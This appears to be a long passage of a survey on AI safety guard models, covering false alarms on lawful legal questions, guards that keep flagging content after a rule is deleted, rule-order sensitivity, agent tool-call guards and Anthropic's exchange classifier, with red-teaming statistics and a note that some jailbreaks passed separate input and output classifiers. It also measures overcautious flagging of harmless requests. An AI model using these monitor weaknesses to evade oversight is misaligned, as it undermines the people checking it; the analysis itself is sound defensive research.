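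Na expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply, rules that combine conditions, and cases where the guard has to look something up. The large gains from reasoning on exam questions in Meta's study make this plausible. A fair test for guards would repeat Na's comparison on such policies, training the same model with and without reasoning and changing the policy while keeping the message the same.

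## COGNIT-Guard: false alarms on lawful questions that contain alarming words

A guard can process a whole message and still give too much weight to a few of its words. Suppose someone asks whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under Article 105 of China's Criminal Law. The question is lawful, but a request for help committing the crime would contain many of the same words. If the guard flags the question because of those words, the result is a keyword-driven false positive.

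*COGNIT-Guard*, a September 2026 study by Hao Chen, measures how often two guard models flag lawful questions that contain alarming words. Its test, DUCS-Bench, draws on Chinese legal consultations, companies' compliance questions and prompts written to attack AI systems. Of its 607 prompts, 238 are lawful compliance questions with alarming terms and 369 are violations. Chen removed 28 prompts that also occurred in the training data but checked only for exact matches, so reworded copies may remain.

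The two guards are the 322-million-parameter version of Laya, which reads the prompt and an audit instruction as one sequence, and CLM-8B, a bi-encoder. Chen also trained a conventional classifier that uses word counts.

| Guard | Lawful questions flagged | Violations missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, untrained | 35.71% | 15.4% | 0.827 |
| CLM-8B, untrained | 90.34% | 0.5% | 0.694 |
| Word counts, trained | 5.88% | 3.8% | 0.980 |
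| Laya, trained | 0.42% | 1.6% | 0.997 |
| CLM-8B, trained (most accurate setting) | 1.68% | 0.8% | 0.9996 |
| CLM-8B, trained (fewest false alarms) | 0.00% | 2.7% | 0.9995 |

"Untrained" means without training on this task. The misses for CLM-8B are calculated from its published accuracy and false positive rate. Untrained CLM-8B catches almost every violation only because it flags 582 of the 607 prompts. A different threshold would not make it reliable, because its AUROC of 0.694 means it scores a lawful question as riskier than a violation in about three of ten pairs.

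Training removed nearly all the false alarms of both guards. Laya wrongly flagged one lawful question, and CLM-8B flagged four or none, depending on the training settings. These counts are too small to rank the two guards, because even with no false alarms among 238 questions, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. For CLM-8B, Chen froze the backbone and trained only the heads, the small networks that turn the backbone's vectors into the ones the model compares, which took less than four seconds.

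### Attention between the question and the alarming words

Chen attributes CLM-8B's extra false alarms to its architecture, on the grounds that a bi-encoder lacks attention between the alarming words and the wording that marks the text as a question, such as "does this constitute a crime under". But both are in the user's prompt, which CLM-8B reads as one sequence, encoding only the safety criteria separately.

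*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) describes the steps in more detail. The backbone processes the text to judge and then the question about it, and the vector at the last token represents both. Only the candidate answers get a separate pass. Roitman describes the backbone's attention as bidirectional, but Basciano and colleagues, who ran the model, report that each token attends only to earlier ones. They stored the computation for each text and reused it for 33 questions placed after it. This changed only 0.35% of decisions, and it would not work if the text's tokens attended to the question. With either type of attention, the last token can draw on every word of the prompt.

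Laya's results also count against Chen's explanation. Laya attends to the whole prompt and the instruction, yet before training it flagged more than a third of the lawful questions. When Chen kept the alarming words and varied the question wording, untrained Laya still put the probability of a violation above 0.88. After training, that probability was 0.003 for lawful questions and 0.992 for attacks.

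Other guards that read the prompt as a whole make similar mistakes. XSTest contains harmless English prompts that use words such as "kill", for example about a computer process. Arbiter, the reasoning guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), flags 4.8% of these prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that in a test for injection detectors, the Granite guard's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three.

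Alarming words may not be the cause of CLM-8B's false alarms. Without training, it also flagged 93% of the safe questions in SafetyBench-ZH, a general Chinese safety test, so it may output "violation" for almost any input.

### How far word counts go

Chen offers a simplified formula for the untrained guards' behaviour:

P(violation) ≈ σ(Σα − Σβ)

Each alarming word adds a weight α, each piece of question wording subtracts a weight β, and σ converts the total into a probability. Suppose the alarming words in a question add up to 3. If the question wording subtracts 1, the total is 2 and the probability is 0.88. If training raises the weight of the question wording to 6, the total is −3 and the probability falls to 0.05. Better weights can therefore fix the false alarm this formula describes, without attention letting one word affect how the model reads another.

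The word-count classifier's result supports this reading. The classifier ignores word order, yet it flagged only 5.88% of the lawful questions, far fewer than either untrained model. The two classes in DUCS-Bench must therefore differ considerably in vocabulary. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 142,658 online comments, where an untrained decision model recognised toxic comments with an AUROC of 0.79 and a trained word-count classifier did so with 0.91.

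If someone asks whether an act is a crime and then asks for help committing it, the word-count formula would still subtract the weight of the question. A guard needs attention within the prompt to handle such requests reliably, and both Laya and CLM-8B have it.

The complete COGNIT-Guard system uses the word-count classifier's result when its confidence is at least 0.70 and sends the remaining prompts to Laya. In a live run of 130 prompts, the classifier classified 123 of them itself, and the system made one error. Responses took 42 milliseconds on average, compared with about 51 if every prompt had gone straight to Laya.

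### Missing information or an untrained boundary

A guard may turn a prompt x into a vector h(x) and then classify the vector. If lawful questions and violations get the same vectors, information is missing, and no classifier that receives only h(x) can separate them. If their vectors differ but the classifier's untrained decision boundary is in the wrong place, training the classifier can fix the errors without changing h(x).

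Chen froze CLM-8B's backbone, so h(x) was the same before and after training. The trained heads received no other information about the prompt, so whatever they used to classify the unseen prompts correctly was already in h(x) before training.

Basciano and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave CLM-8B text descriptions of Windows programs and asked whether each program was malware. CLM-8B's AUROC was 0.719 without training and 0.994 with trained heads on the same frozen backbone. A simple classifier applied directly to the backbone's vectors reached 0.996. Nine other decision models, including a Laya model of the size Chen used, also reached at least 0.985 with trained heads. Before training, those models had lacked a good boundary too, even though they read the question and answers jointly.

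Qwen3-8B, the language model inside CLM-8B, also has internal vectors that are useful for ordinary safety judgments. In *PGuard* (2026), small classifiers that read these vectors averaged an F1 of 0.82 to 0.83 on six sets of prompts. Two separate guards built on Qwen3-8B averaged 0.81 and 0.83.

Sometimes a guard ranks texts well and only its threshold is wrong. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.905 for Jev on tests of detecting AI misbehaviour. Choosing a new threshold from ten labelled examples raised its median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79, but brought no gain on the tests with validated labels. CLM-8B needed more than a new threshold because it also ranked the texts poorly.

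A small trained head does not always help. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) trained new heads for CLM-8B on 10,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Accuracy on five tests of judging responses changed by between −3 and +6 points. At best, the model chose the better of two responses 65% of the time, while a reward model of about the same size scored 95% on the same test. In this task, CLM-8B encodes each response separately from the request, so the heads have to judge how well the two fit together from two finished vectors. Separate encoding may have lost information that the heads could not recover, but the reward model may also have scored higher because its developers trained it specifically to judge responses.

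### SafetyBench-ZH and rehearsal

Chen also checked whether training on compliance questions makes the guards worse at other safety judgments. The test used 2,100 questions from SafetyBench-ZH, 300 from each of seven categories, with the multiple-choice format converted to "safe" or "unsafe". In the rehearsal condition, Chen added 458 examples that were not in the test to the compliance training to preserve broader skills.

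| Guard | Training | Accuracy | Safe questions flagged | Unsafe questions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | None | 60.3% | 24.7% | 30% |
| Laya | Compliance | 56.8% | 27.0% | 24% |
| Laya | Compliance and rehearsal | 65.0% | 19.8% | 34% |
| CLM-8B | None | 36.4% | 92.8% | 96% |
| CLM-8B | Compliance | 55.1% | 40.8% | 47% |
| CLM-8B | Compliance and rehearsal | 64.1% | 24.8% | 42% |

Laya lost 3.5 points overall after the compliance training, and its accuracy on offensive language fell from 55% to 47%. CLM-8B gained 19 points because it no longer flagged nearly everything. Chen nevertheless describes the harm from specialised training as an "alignment tax" on both architectures. Rehearsal improved both guards on COGNIT-Guard without hurting them on DUCS-Bench, where Laya then got 605 of the 607 prompts right and CLM-8B got 606.

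The accuracy column makes the guards look better than they are. The test has 1,406 safe questions, so a guard that always answered "safe" would score 67%, above every row of the table. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is more informative. After compliance training, Laya flagged a smaller share of the unsafe questions than of the safe ones. Even with rehearsal, the difference between the two shares was only 15 points for Laya and 17 for CLM-8B. Near-perfect results on DUCS-Bench are poor evidence of how either guard would handle a wider range of messages. Converting the test from multiple choice may also have produced some doubtful labels.

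### What a matched comparison would need

DUCS-Bench uses the same audit instruction for every prompt, so the right verdict depends only on the prompt. The task is therefore a single-text judgment, as with GLiNER Guard's fixed labels, and the benchmark can't measure what a guard loses by encoding a changing instruction separately from the prompt.

The two models also differ in much more than when their inputs interact. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* and Basciano and colleagues give these details:

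| | Laya | CLM-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.32 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Backbone | mmBERT-base, a multilingual encoder | Qwen3-8B, a generative language model |
| Original training | Choosing among options, with rewards for accurate probabilities | Matching a situation to an action |
| Input limit | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |

Laya's training aims at calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. CLM-8B's training does not, and Roitman notes that such models need a separate calibration step. Nandakishore found CLM-8B overconfident by up to 40 percentage points and largely corrected this by dividing all its scores by one constant. But this correction doesn't change which answer scores highest, so it would not have removed any of the 215 false alarms on DUCS-Bench.

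A larger model size could hide a disadvantage of separate encoding. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) compares models on a relational task, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. As model size grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the cross-encoder's lead over the bi-encoder shrank from 10.5 F1 points (83.0 vs. 72.5) to 2.6 (84.1 vs. 81.5). CLM-8B is about 25 times the size of Laya, so a tie between them would be weak evidence about architecture even on a relational test.

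A matched comparison would build both guards from the same backbone, train the same parts on the same examples and calibrate both on the same data. Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, came close to this with a biomedical encoder. One version encoded a text separately from the question and answer options, and the other read all three together, with an extra two-layer network on top. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, the separate version was 0.6 points behind on tasks from its training, which could be chance. On three tasks it had not seen, it was 9.4 points behind. DUCS-Bench tests a guard on the task it has just learned, which is where Deka found almost no difference.

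The comparison would also need a crossed test, which pairs the same questions with different instructions, including some absent from training. For example, the question about Article 105 is suitable for a legal advice service but off-topic for a children's maths tutor.

Laya might do badly on that test even though it reads everything together. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) put customer-support routing rules only in the definitions of the answer options. The 322-million-parameter Laya scored 60–67%, where guessing gives 50%. Von, another small model that reads the text and definitions together, scored 85%.

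## Guards given a written policy: whether they follow the rules supplied

A policy-conditioned guard receives the rules as input each time it runs, so an operator can change a rule without retraining the guard. Laya's low score on routing rules showed that a small joint reader can make little use of the definitions it is given. Larger guards built for written policies do better, but many still flag content after the operator has removed the rule against it.

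### How the rules reach the guard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a current open-weight guard of this kind. According to Mozilla's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the operator's policy becomes the system message and the content to judge becomes the user message. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The page gives an F1 of 0.92 on WildGuardMix, a general safety test, and false positive rates of 10% on XSTest and 44% on OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless prompts that look risky. These tests apply one standard of harm throughout, so they don't measure whether the guard would change its verdict under another policy.

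A guard that reads the policy and the content in one sequence can relate them, but it can also ignore the policy. The training examples determine which it learns to do. Suppose every request for a fake prescription in the training data comes with a policy that forbids fake prescriptions. The guard can then fit the data equally well by learning to flag requests for fake prescriptions or by learning to flag whatever the policy forbids, but only the second works when an operator changes the rules.

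*Jev-Guard* (2026) reports a case where a guard fails to apply an edited policy. An agent asks to keep public analytics data for 90 days, and the policy allows up to 90. After an edit cuts the limit to 30 days, the same request breaks the policy, but the guard still classifies it as compliant.

### Deleting the rule that the content breaks

DynaGuard is a family of guards trained to apply rules that the operator supplies. Its companion test, DynaBench, gives each example its own list of rules, averaging 13.8 and reaching up to 91. Guards with a fixed list of harms catch almost none of its violations. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of one such guard, Qwen3Guard. One caught five of the 267 violations and the other caught six.

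*LPG* (Latent Policy Guardrail) tested whether guards depend on the specific rule that a text breaks. The test deleted that rule and kept the others, so the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard, switched in only 36%.

These percentages depend on which cases are counted. *LPG* defines the flip rate as the share of violating cases whose verdict correctly flips to safe, but doesn't specify whether those cases include ones the guard never flagged. If they do, a guard that calls everything safe scores 100%.

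Qwen3-4B comes close to being such a guard. With the full policy, its accuracy was 63% and its F1 only 27%, which implies that it caught about a fifth of the violations. If the violations it missed had counted as flips, its flip rate would probably have been around 80% or higher. The reported rate was 64%, which suggests that *LPG* counted only the cases each guard had flagged. If so, Qwen3-4B's rate covers only the few violations it caught, while DynaGuard's covers about half of the violations.

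*LPG* concludes that specialised training eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about a policy. The difference between the two groups of cases weakens that conclusion. Still, DynaGuard kept flagging most of the content after the rule against it was removed, which is a serious failure regardless of how the other models performed.

The LPG guard has the same problem. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the audit described earlier, found that more than half of LPG's unsafe verdicts stayed the same after the broken rule was removed. The audit used only cases that LPG had flagged, so the ambiguity about never-flagged cases doesn't arise. LPG seemed to handle its policy well in other respects. It identified the position of the broken rule correctly 91–95% of the time, and adding irrelevant rules wrongly changed an unsafe verdict to safe in only 2.7% of cases. LPG can evidently find the broken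 rule, even though its verdict often doesn't depend on that rule.

The training data probably explain this. LPG's training set pairs every text with a varied list of rules, but the list for a violating text always includes the rule it breaks. So LPG never had to learn that a text it would normally flag is acceptable when no listed rule forbids it.

### Changing the order of the rules

A list of independent rules means the same thing in any order. *LPG* tested whether guards treat it that way by giving them the rules of GuardSet-X, another test with written policies, in different orders:

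| Guard | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Consistency of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard lost more than seven points under reordering. If order affected its verdicts only at random, the original order should have scored no better on average than the others, so DynaGuard probably relied on something about the original arrangement. GuardReasoner gained six points, but a third of its verdicts were inconsistent, so its result is no more reassuring. In the later audit, LPG's verdicts were 92.5% consistent under reordering.

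Generative guards are sensitive to rule order because they read the rules as one sequence. The vectors for the fifth rule depend on the four rules before it, and every token also carries information about its position. A guard that encodes each rule separately produces the same vector for a rule wherever it appears in the list. If the guard flags content when any rule matches, it gives the same answer in every order.

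A guard can also read the content and the rules together without the order of the rules affecting its judgment. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), from Ant Group, describes a method that puts the rules after the content. Each rule can attend to the content and to itself, but not to the other rules. Every rule also gets the same starting position, as if it came directly after the content. The model can then check all the rules in one pass, and their order makes no difference. With 30 rules, this made the 2-billion-parameter version of SingGuard more than five times as fast.

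Because this method puts the rules last, the operator can't reuse the policy's computation from one message to the next. A rule also can't be modified by another rule that its tokens can't attend to. *SafePyramid* (2026) builds test policies that keep a set of base rules word for word and add separate exceptions that override them. If the model checks "do not discuss medication doses" without access to "pharmacists may ask about doses", it will flag a pharmacist who asks about doses. The operator would have to write the exception into the rule itself or combine the separate answers in code.

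### PolicyShiftBench

The deletion test changes the policy in one direction, making a flagged text acceptable. PolicyShiftBench, introduced in *PolicyShiftGuard*, includes changes in both directions. Its 2,000 items use 265 images, each paired with 7.55 policies on average, and 262 of the images are allowed under some policies and blocked under others. For example, a medical education policy permits nudity in a medical context, while a family-safe policy blocks it everywhere.

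To label the images, three models recorded facts about each one, such as whether it contains a weapon or a licence plate. A program then applied each policy's rules to the majority answers, so the models didn't decide what was acceptable. People who judged a sample of the images without seeing the labels chose the same label 88–90% of the time.

The test's main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of items with the same image and risk category but opposite correct verdicts. A guard gets credit only if it judges both items correctly. A guard that ignores the policy scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

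| Model | Type | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised guard | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | Specialised guard | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | Specialised guard | 57.9 | 10.5 |
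| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | Trained for this task | 76.9 | 72.1 |

F1 can be misleading here. About half of the items are violations, so a guard that flagged every image would have an F1 of about 67%. GuardReasoner-VL-3B's F1 of 59% therefore shows no skill. Its Policy Shift Score is 3%, which means it almost never changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes. All the specialised guards have Policy Shift Scores far below random guessing, because a guard that guesses at least sometimes gives different verdicts on the same image.

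A guard can't succeed on the Policy Shift Score by using the image alone, because each pair applies two policies to the same image, and one permits what the other blocks. But a guard could get some pairs right without looking at the image, by flagging under policies that sound strict and allowing under policies that sound lenient. Running the test with the images hidden would measure how often this shortcut works. A full crossed test would also need pairs in which the policy stays the same and the image changes.

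### Training on matched pairs

PolicyShiftGuard learned in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-VL. In the first, it trained on images labelled under varying policies, with the order and names of the rules shuffled. In the second, it trained on matched pairs: the same image under a policy that blocks it and a policy that permits it. Let s₊ be the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy and s₋ its score under the permitting one. The training adds the penalty

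max(0, m − (s₊ − s₋))

which disappears only when the blocking policy raises the score by at least the margin m. A model that ignores the policy gives both items the same score and pays the full penalty m on every pair.

Removing this penalty lowered average F1 by 10.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 17.7 points for the 7-billion one. These drops are larger than the gain from the pairs, because the second stage without the penalty made both models worse than they had been after the first. The full second stage raised F1 by only 0.9 and 4.0 points over the first.

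The second stage's more important effect on the 7B model was to raise its Policy Shift Score on policies held out from training from 57.5 to 70.4. Its score on policies like those in its training fell from 83.1 to 73.8, a loss that an operator who writes new rules would probably accept.

The published results also imply that training on the same task without shuffling the rules raised the 7B model's score on held-out policies from 0 to about 67. Shuffling then lowered that score by 9.7 points, although it raised F1. So most of the improvement came from training on images whose labels depend on the policy.

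### Relabelling content under edited rules

SingGuard's training applies a similar idea to text and images together. Bai and colleagues edited rules by widening them, narrowing them or adding exemptions, and then relabelled the same content under the new policy. They tested the result on 2,000 examples, 500 for each combination of the usual verdict and the verdict under the supplied rules. The table gives accuracy for SingGuard with written reasoning and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model:

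| Usual verdict | Verdict under the supplied rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Average | | 64.65% | 74.15% |

SingGuard improved only where the right answer was "unsafe". It got better at enforcing new restrictions but slightly worse at allowing content that no active rule covers, which is what the deletion test measures. On average, it caught 21 percentage points more violations across the two "unsafe" rows and wrongly flagged only 2 points more of the acceptable content across the two "safe" rows, so the gain isn't just the result of a lower threshold for flagging. But Bai and colleagues conclude that a guard must learn when a risk falls outside the active policy, and SingGuard hasn't solved that problem.

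It is also unclear how much relabelling contributed, because *SingGuard* doesn't compare the guard with a version trained without the relabelled examples.

### Naming the broken clause

Another remedy is to make the guard name the rule the content breaks. LPG's developers expected this to tie each verdict to a specific clause, but they did not test its effect separately. The later audit suggests the effect is limited, since LPG usually names the right rule but still flags the content when that rule is removed from the policy.

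When a guard names the rules it thinks were broken, an operator can see which verdicts rest on the wrong rule. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard, a family of guards for agents, with a reward that is highest when the guard lists exactly the broken rules. A partly correct list gets a smaller reward, and naming a rule that isn't in the policy is penalized. They tested it on AdaptiveSafety, a set of 1,000 examples whose policies contain 1 to 100 rules. AdaGuard-8B gave the right overall verdict on 89.5% of them and the exact set of broken rules on 77.1%, compared with 76.1% and 52.7% for GPT-5.2. About a quarter of GPT-5.2's answers therefore had the right verdict but an incorrect or incomplete list of rules, and a test that checked only "safe" or "unsafe" would miss those errors.

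AdaptiveSafety also includes examples that keep the agent's actions the same but change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy. Others keep the policy the same but change what the agent did, for example from carrying out a request to refusing it. A failed tool call still violates a rule against attempting the operation, but not a rule against completing it.

AdaGuard's lead doesn't carry over to DynaBench:

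| Guard | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 83.6% |

Each specialised guard does best on the test its own developers built. LPG's large lead over DynaGuard-8B, 97% to 82%, likewise came on held-out examples from GuardSet-X, a dataset LPG had trained on. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, the two were almost tied at 72.2% and 71.8%. Guards will therefore probably score lower on an operator's unusual policy than their headline results. Jev and GPT-5.2 scored more evenly across the two tests in the table, although neither was the best at AdaptiveSafety.

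### Whether reasoning helps when the policy varies

Na found that written reasoning did not improve a guard's accuracy on tests with fixed labels, but expected it to matter for complicated policies. *LPG* comes close to testing this prediction. LPG normally replaces written reasoning with ten vectors that the model feeds back into itself, four for the user's intent and six for the policy. On the modified DynaBench, a version that gave its verdict immediately scored 68.1%, the version with ten vectors scored 72.2%, and a version with written reasoning scored 73.1%. All three used the same base model and training data.

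SingGuard gained less from reasoning, which raised its accuracy under changing rules from 72.0% to 74.2% and its time per example from 0.43 to 7.28 seconds. A hybrid mode, which reasons only when its first answer is uncertain, reached 73.8% at 0.67 seconds per example.

The results for images are mixed. Reasoning raised the Policy Shift Score of Qwen3.5-4B, which had no training on the task, from 4.4 to 17.8, but took 20 seconds per item. But among models trained on the task, those that wrote out their reasoning did worse. After the first stage of training, the 7B version of PolicyShiftGuard had an average F1 of 72.9 without reasoning and 64.0 with it. Reasoning seems to help a model that hasn't learned to apply policies, but training on correctly labeled examples helps far more and adds no time when the model is used.

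### When the verdict also depends on an action and the current state

A guard for an agent may need to relate more than two inputs. Suppose an assistant is allowed to open only the medical records of the person it serves. The guard must then relate the rule, the record number in the tool call, and the database entry that gives the record's owner.

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, built a guard for such decisions at Amazon. It reads the user's request, the proposed tool call, the policy, the state visible before the call, and the tool's description. Their test has 1,374 episodes covering ten kinds of rule, such as spending limits, forbidden hours and actions that need two approvals. Every violating call uses a tool the policy permits, so the guard can't succeed by learning a list of forbidden tools. The limits and identifiers also vary between scenarios, so the guard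 has to read them each time.

The next table gives results for scenarios similar to those in training, with results for less similar ones in brackets:

| Arrangement | Episodes where a violation got through | Harmless episodes refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% (99.3%) | 0% (0%) |
| Agent given the policy | 14.8% (13.2%) | 8.8% (9.2%) |
| Untrained Qwen3-14B as guard | 19.6% (17.1%) | 3.6% (2.0%) |
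| Qwen3-14B trained as guard | 8.2% (7.9%) | 7.5% (5.9%) |

On both measures, the trained guard does better than giving the policy to the agent. The setup doesn't obviously favour either approach. An agent that knows the policy can choose a different action, while the guard only judges calls proposed by an agent that doesn't know it. An operator could also use both.

Training improved the guard's ability to recognise violations less than it appears from the table. The guard can pass a call, monitor it, ask for verification, propose a change or block it, and only blocking stops the call. If the last three responses all count as flagging a call, the untrained guard flagged 96.7% of violating calls in the familiar scenarios and the trained guard flagged 96.8%. Training mainly taught the guard to block calls that it had previously sent for verification. Even so, when Shang and colleagues treated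 all three responses as blocks, the trained guard let fewer violations through and blocked fewer harmless episodes.

Many of these rules can be checked without a language model. Shang and colleagues' labelling process includes a program that checks conditions such as whether a transfer exceeds $500. They suggest using such checks where they exist and a guard for rules that nobody has turned into code, but they didn't compare the two approaches.

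All the test policies come from the same ten templates as the training policies, so the test gives little evidence of how the guard handles new kinds of rule. On 180 cases from a different, simulated environment, training reduced the share of violations the guard missed from 20% to 2.2%, but the share of harmless cases it blocked rose by about 13 percentage points. On VIOLA, a test with records of several agents working together, the trained guard raised at least one false alarm in 12 of the 18 harmless records, up from 11 before training. Records average about 15 calls, so even a modest error rate per call can stop most harmless tasks.

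## Anthropic's change from separate input and output classifiers to one that reads the exchange

A written policy is one kind of second text that a guard may need. When the guard judges a response, the request is another. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot one of two questions, and the chatbot answers in one word:

| | "Yes." | "No." |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to leave a toddler alone overnight? | harmful | safe |
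| Does a toddler who swallowed a button battery need a hospital? | safe | harmful |

This follows the same pattern as the tutor and pharmacy cases, so scoring the request and the reply separately can get at most three of the four cells right. Most replies are longer and repeat enough of the request for a guard to judge them alone, but the guard needs the request when the reply doesn't state its subject.

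Requests for dangerous information usually follow a simpler pattern, in which the exchange is unsafe if the model answers fully and safe if it refuses. If the full answer looks innocent by itself, an "either one flags" rule can catch the exchange only by blocking the request, whatever the model would have replied.

### BeaverTails and WildGuard

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued against blocking on the request alone, because many worrying questions have a good answer that steers the user away from harm. Its annotators therefore judged each question and answer together. A pair counted as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 harm categories, however provocative the question. The larger release has 333,963 labels for 99,734 distinct pairs, and annotators agreed on whether a pair was safe about 82% of the time.

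Many other datasets label the intent of the prompt. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that a harmful question with a refusal can therefore be labeled safe in BeaverTails and unsafe elsewhere, so a guard may lose points on a benchmark just because it judges a different unit from the one the benchmark labels.

BeaverTails is about half of a crossed test. Most questions in its first release have three different answers, so a guard can't determine the label from the question alone. But a model wrote each answer for one particular question, and the dataset doesn't pair that answer with other questions, so a guard could do well by reading only the answers.

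*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a prompt and response together and judge whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The third judgment is necessary because harm labels can't show that a model is overcautious. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, correct instructions and "I can't provide instructions for acts of violence" would both be labeled harmless.

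On Rao and colleagues' test, WildGuard's F1 was 88.9 for harmful prompts and 88.6 for refusals but 75.4 for harmful responses. GPT-4 also did worst on harmful responses, at 77.3. The human annotators agreed least about harmful responses too, so unclear labels probably explain part of the gap.

### The 2025 system: one classifier for each side

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose separate input and output classifiers for its first system of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, where one strategy works for most questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

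Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. It used these to train two classifiers. The input classifier read the prompt. The output classifier read only the response and estimated after every token how likely the finished response was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the response. Because this check ran during generation, users could see the response as the model wrote it.

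The separate classifiers blocked most attacks, so the prompt or the response alone was evidently enough to recognise most of them. On a sample of prompts from people paid to break the system, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against Claude's own safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. An improved version cut the success rate on a separate set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

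Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the public announcement of the system, reports on a week-long demo with eight levels. In the demo, 339 people passed at least one level and four passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues had foreseen a gap between the two classifiers, so they trained the input classifier to block requests for responses that nobody could understand without seeing the request. Blocking this whole kind of request replaces a relational judgment with a judgment about a single text. But if the input classifier misses such a request, the output classifier can't correct the mistake because it doesn't see the request. Later testing found attacks that passed both classifiers because neither the prompt nor the response looked harmful enough by itself.

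### How the exchange classifier works

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with one exchange classifier. It works in four steps:

1. The classifier reads the prompt by itself, like an input classifier, and the system can block it before the model replies.
2. When the model starts to reply, the classifier receives the new tokens in batches. They follow the prompt in the same sequence.
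3. Attention lets each new token draw on the prompt and on the reply so far, and the classifier updates its verdict.
4. If the classifier flags the exchange at any point, the system stops the reply.

The classifier can store its computation for the prompt and reuse it for every batch as the reply grows, just as a generative guard that receives its policy first can reuse its computation for the policy.

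Cunningham and colleagues applied their input classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, to the whole exchange without training it further for this task, so the main change was the text it received.

That is surprising, given that the guards described earlier kept flagging content after the rule against it was removed. One likely reason is that the input to a chatbot in a long conversation includes its earlier replies, so the input classifier was already reading both sides to some extent. The standard of harm also stayed the same. An exchange classifier has to interpret a reply in context, but it doesn't have to reverse its verdict when an operator rewrites a rule.

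### What the red-teaming shows

Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by paying people to attack them (red-teaming). Participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer, as measured by an automated grader.

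Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate per query. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing power than the separate classifiers.

These counts are small. Suppose both systems were equally easy to break. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the queries, so about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities should have fallen on it. The probability of two or fewer is

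P(X ≤ 2) = Σₖ₌₀² C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25

A split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would therefore occur by chance about one time in four. The calculation assumes that the vulnerabilities are independent, so the evidence is even weaker if one skilled participant found several of them.

The new system judged responses with a larger model as well as more context, since the old output classifier was smaller than Haiku 3.5. The systems also guarded different models. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the choice of guarded model matters much, since earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is. They don't make a similar argument about the size of the output classifier.

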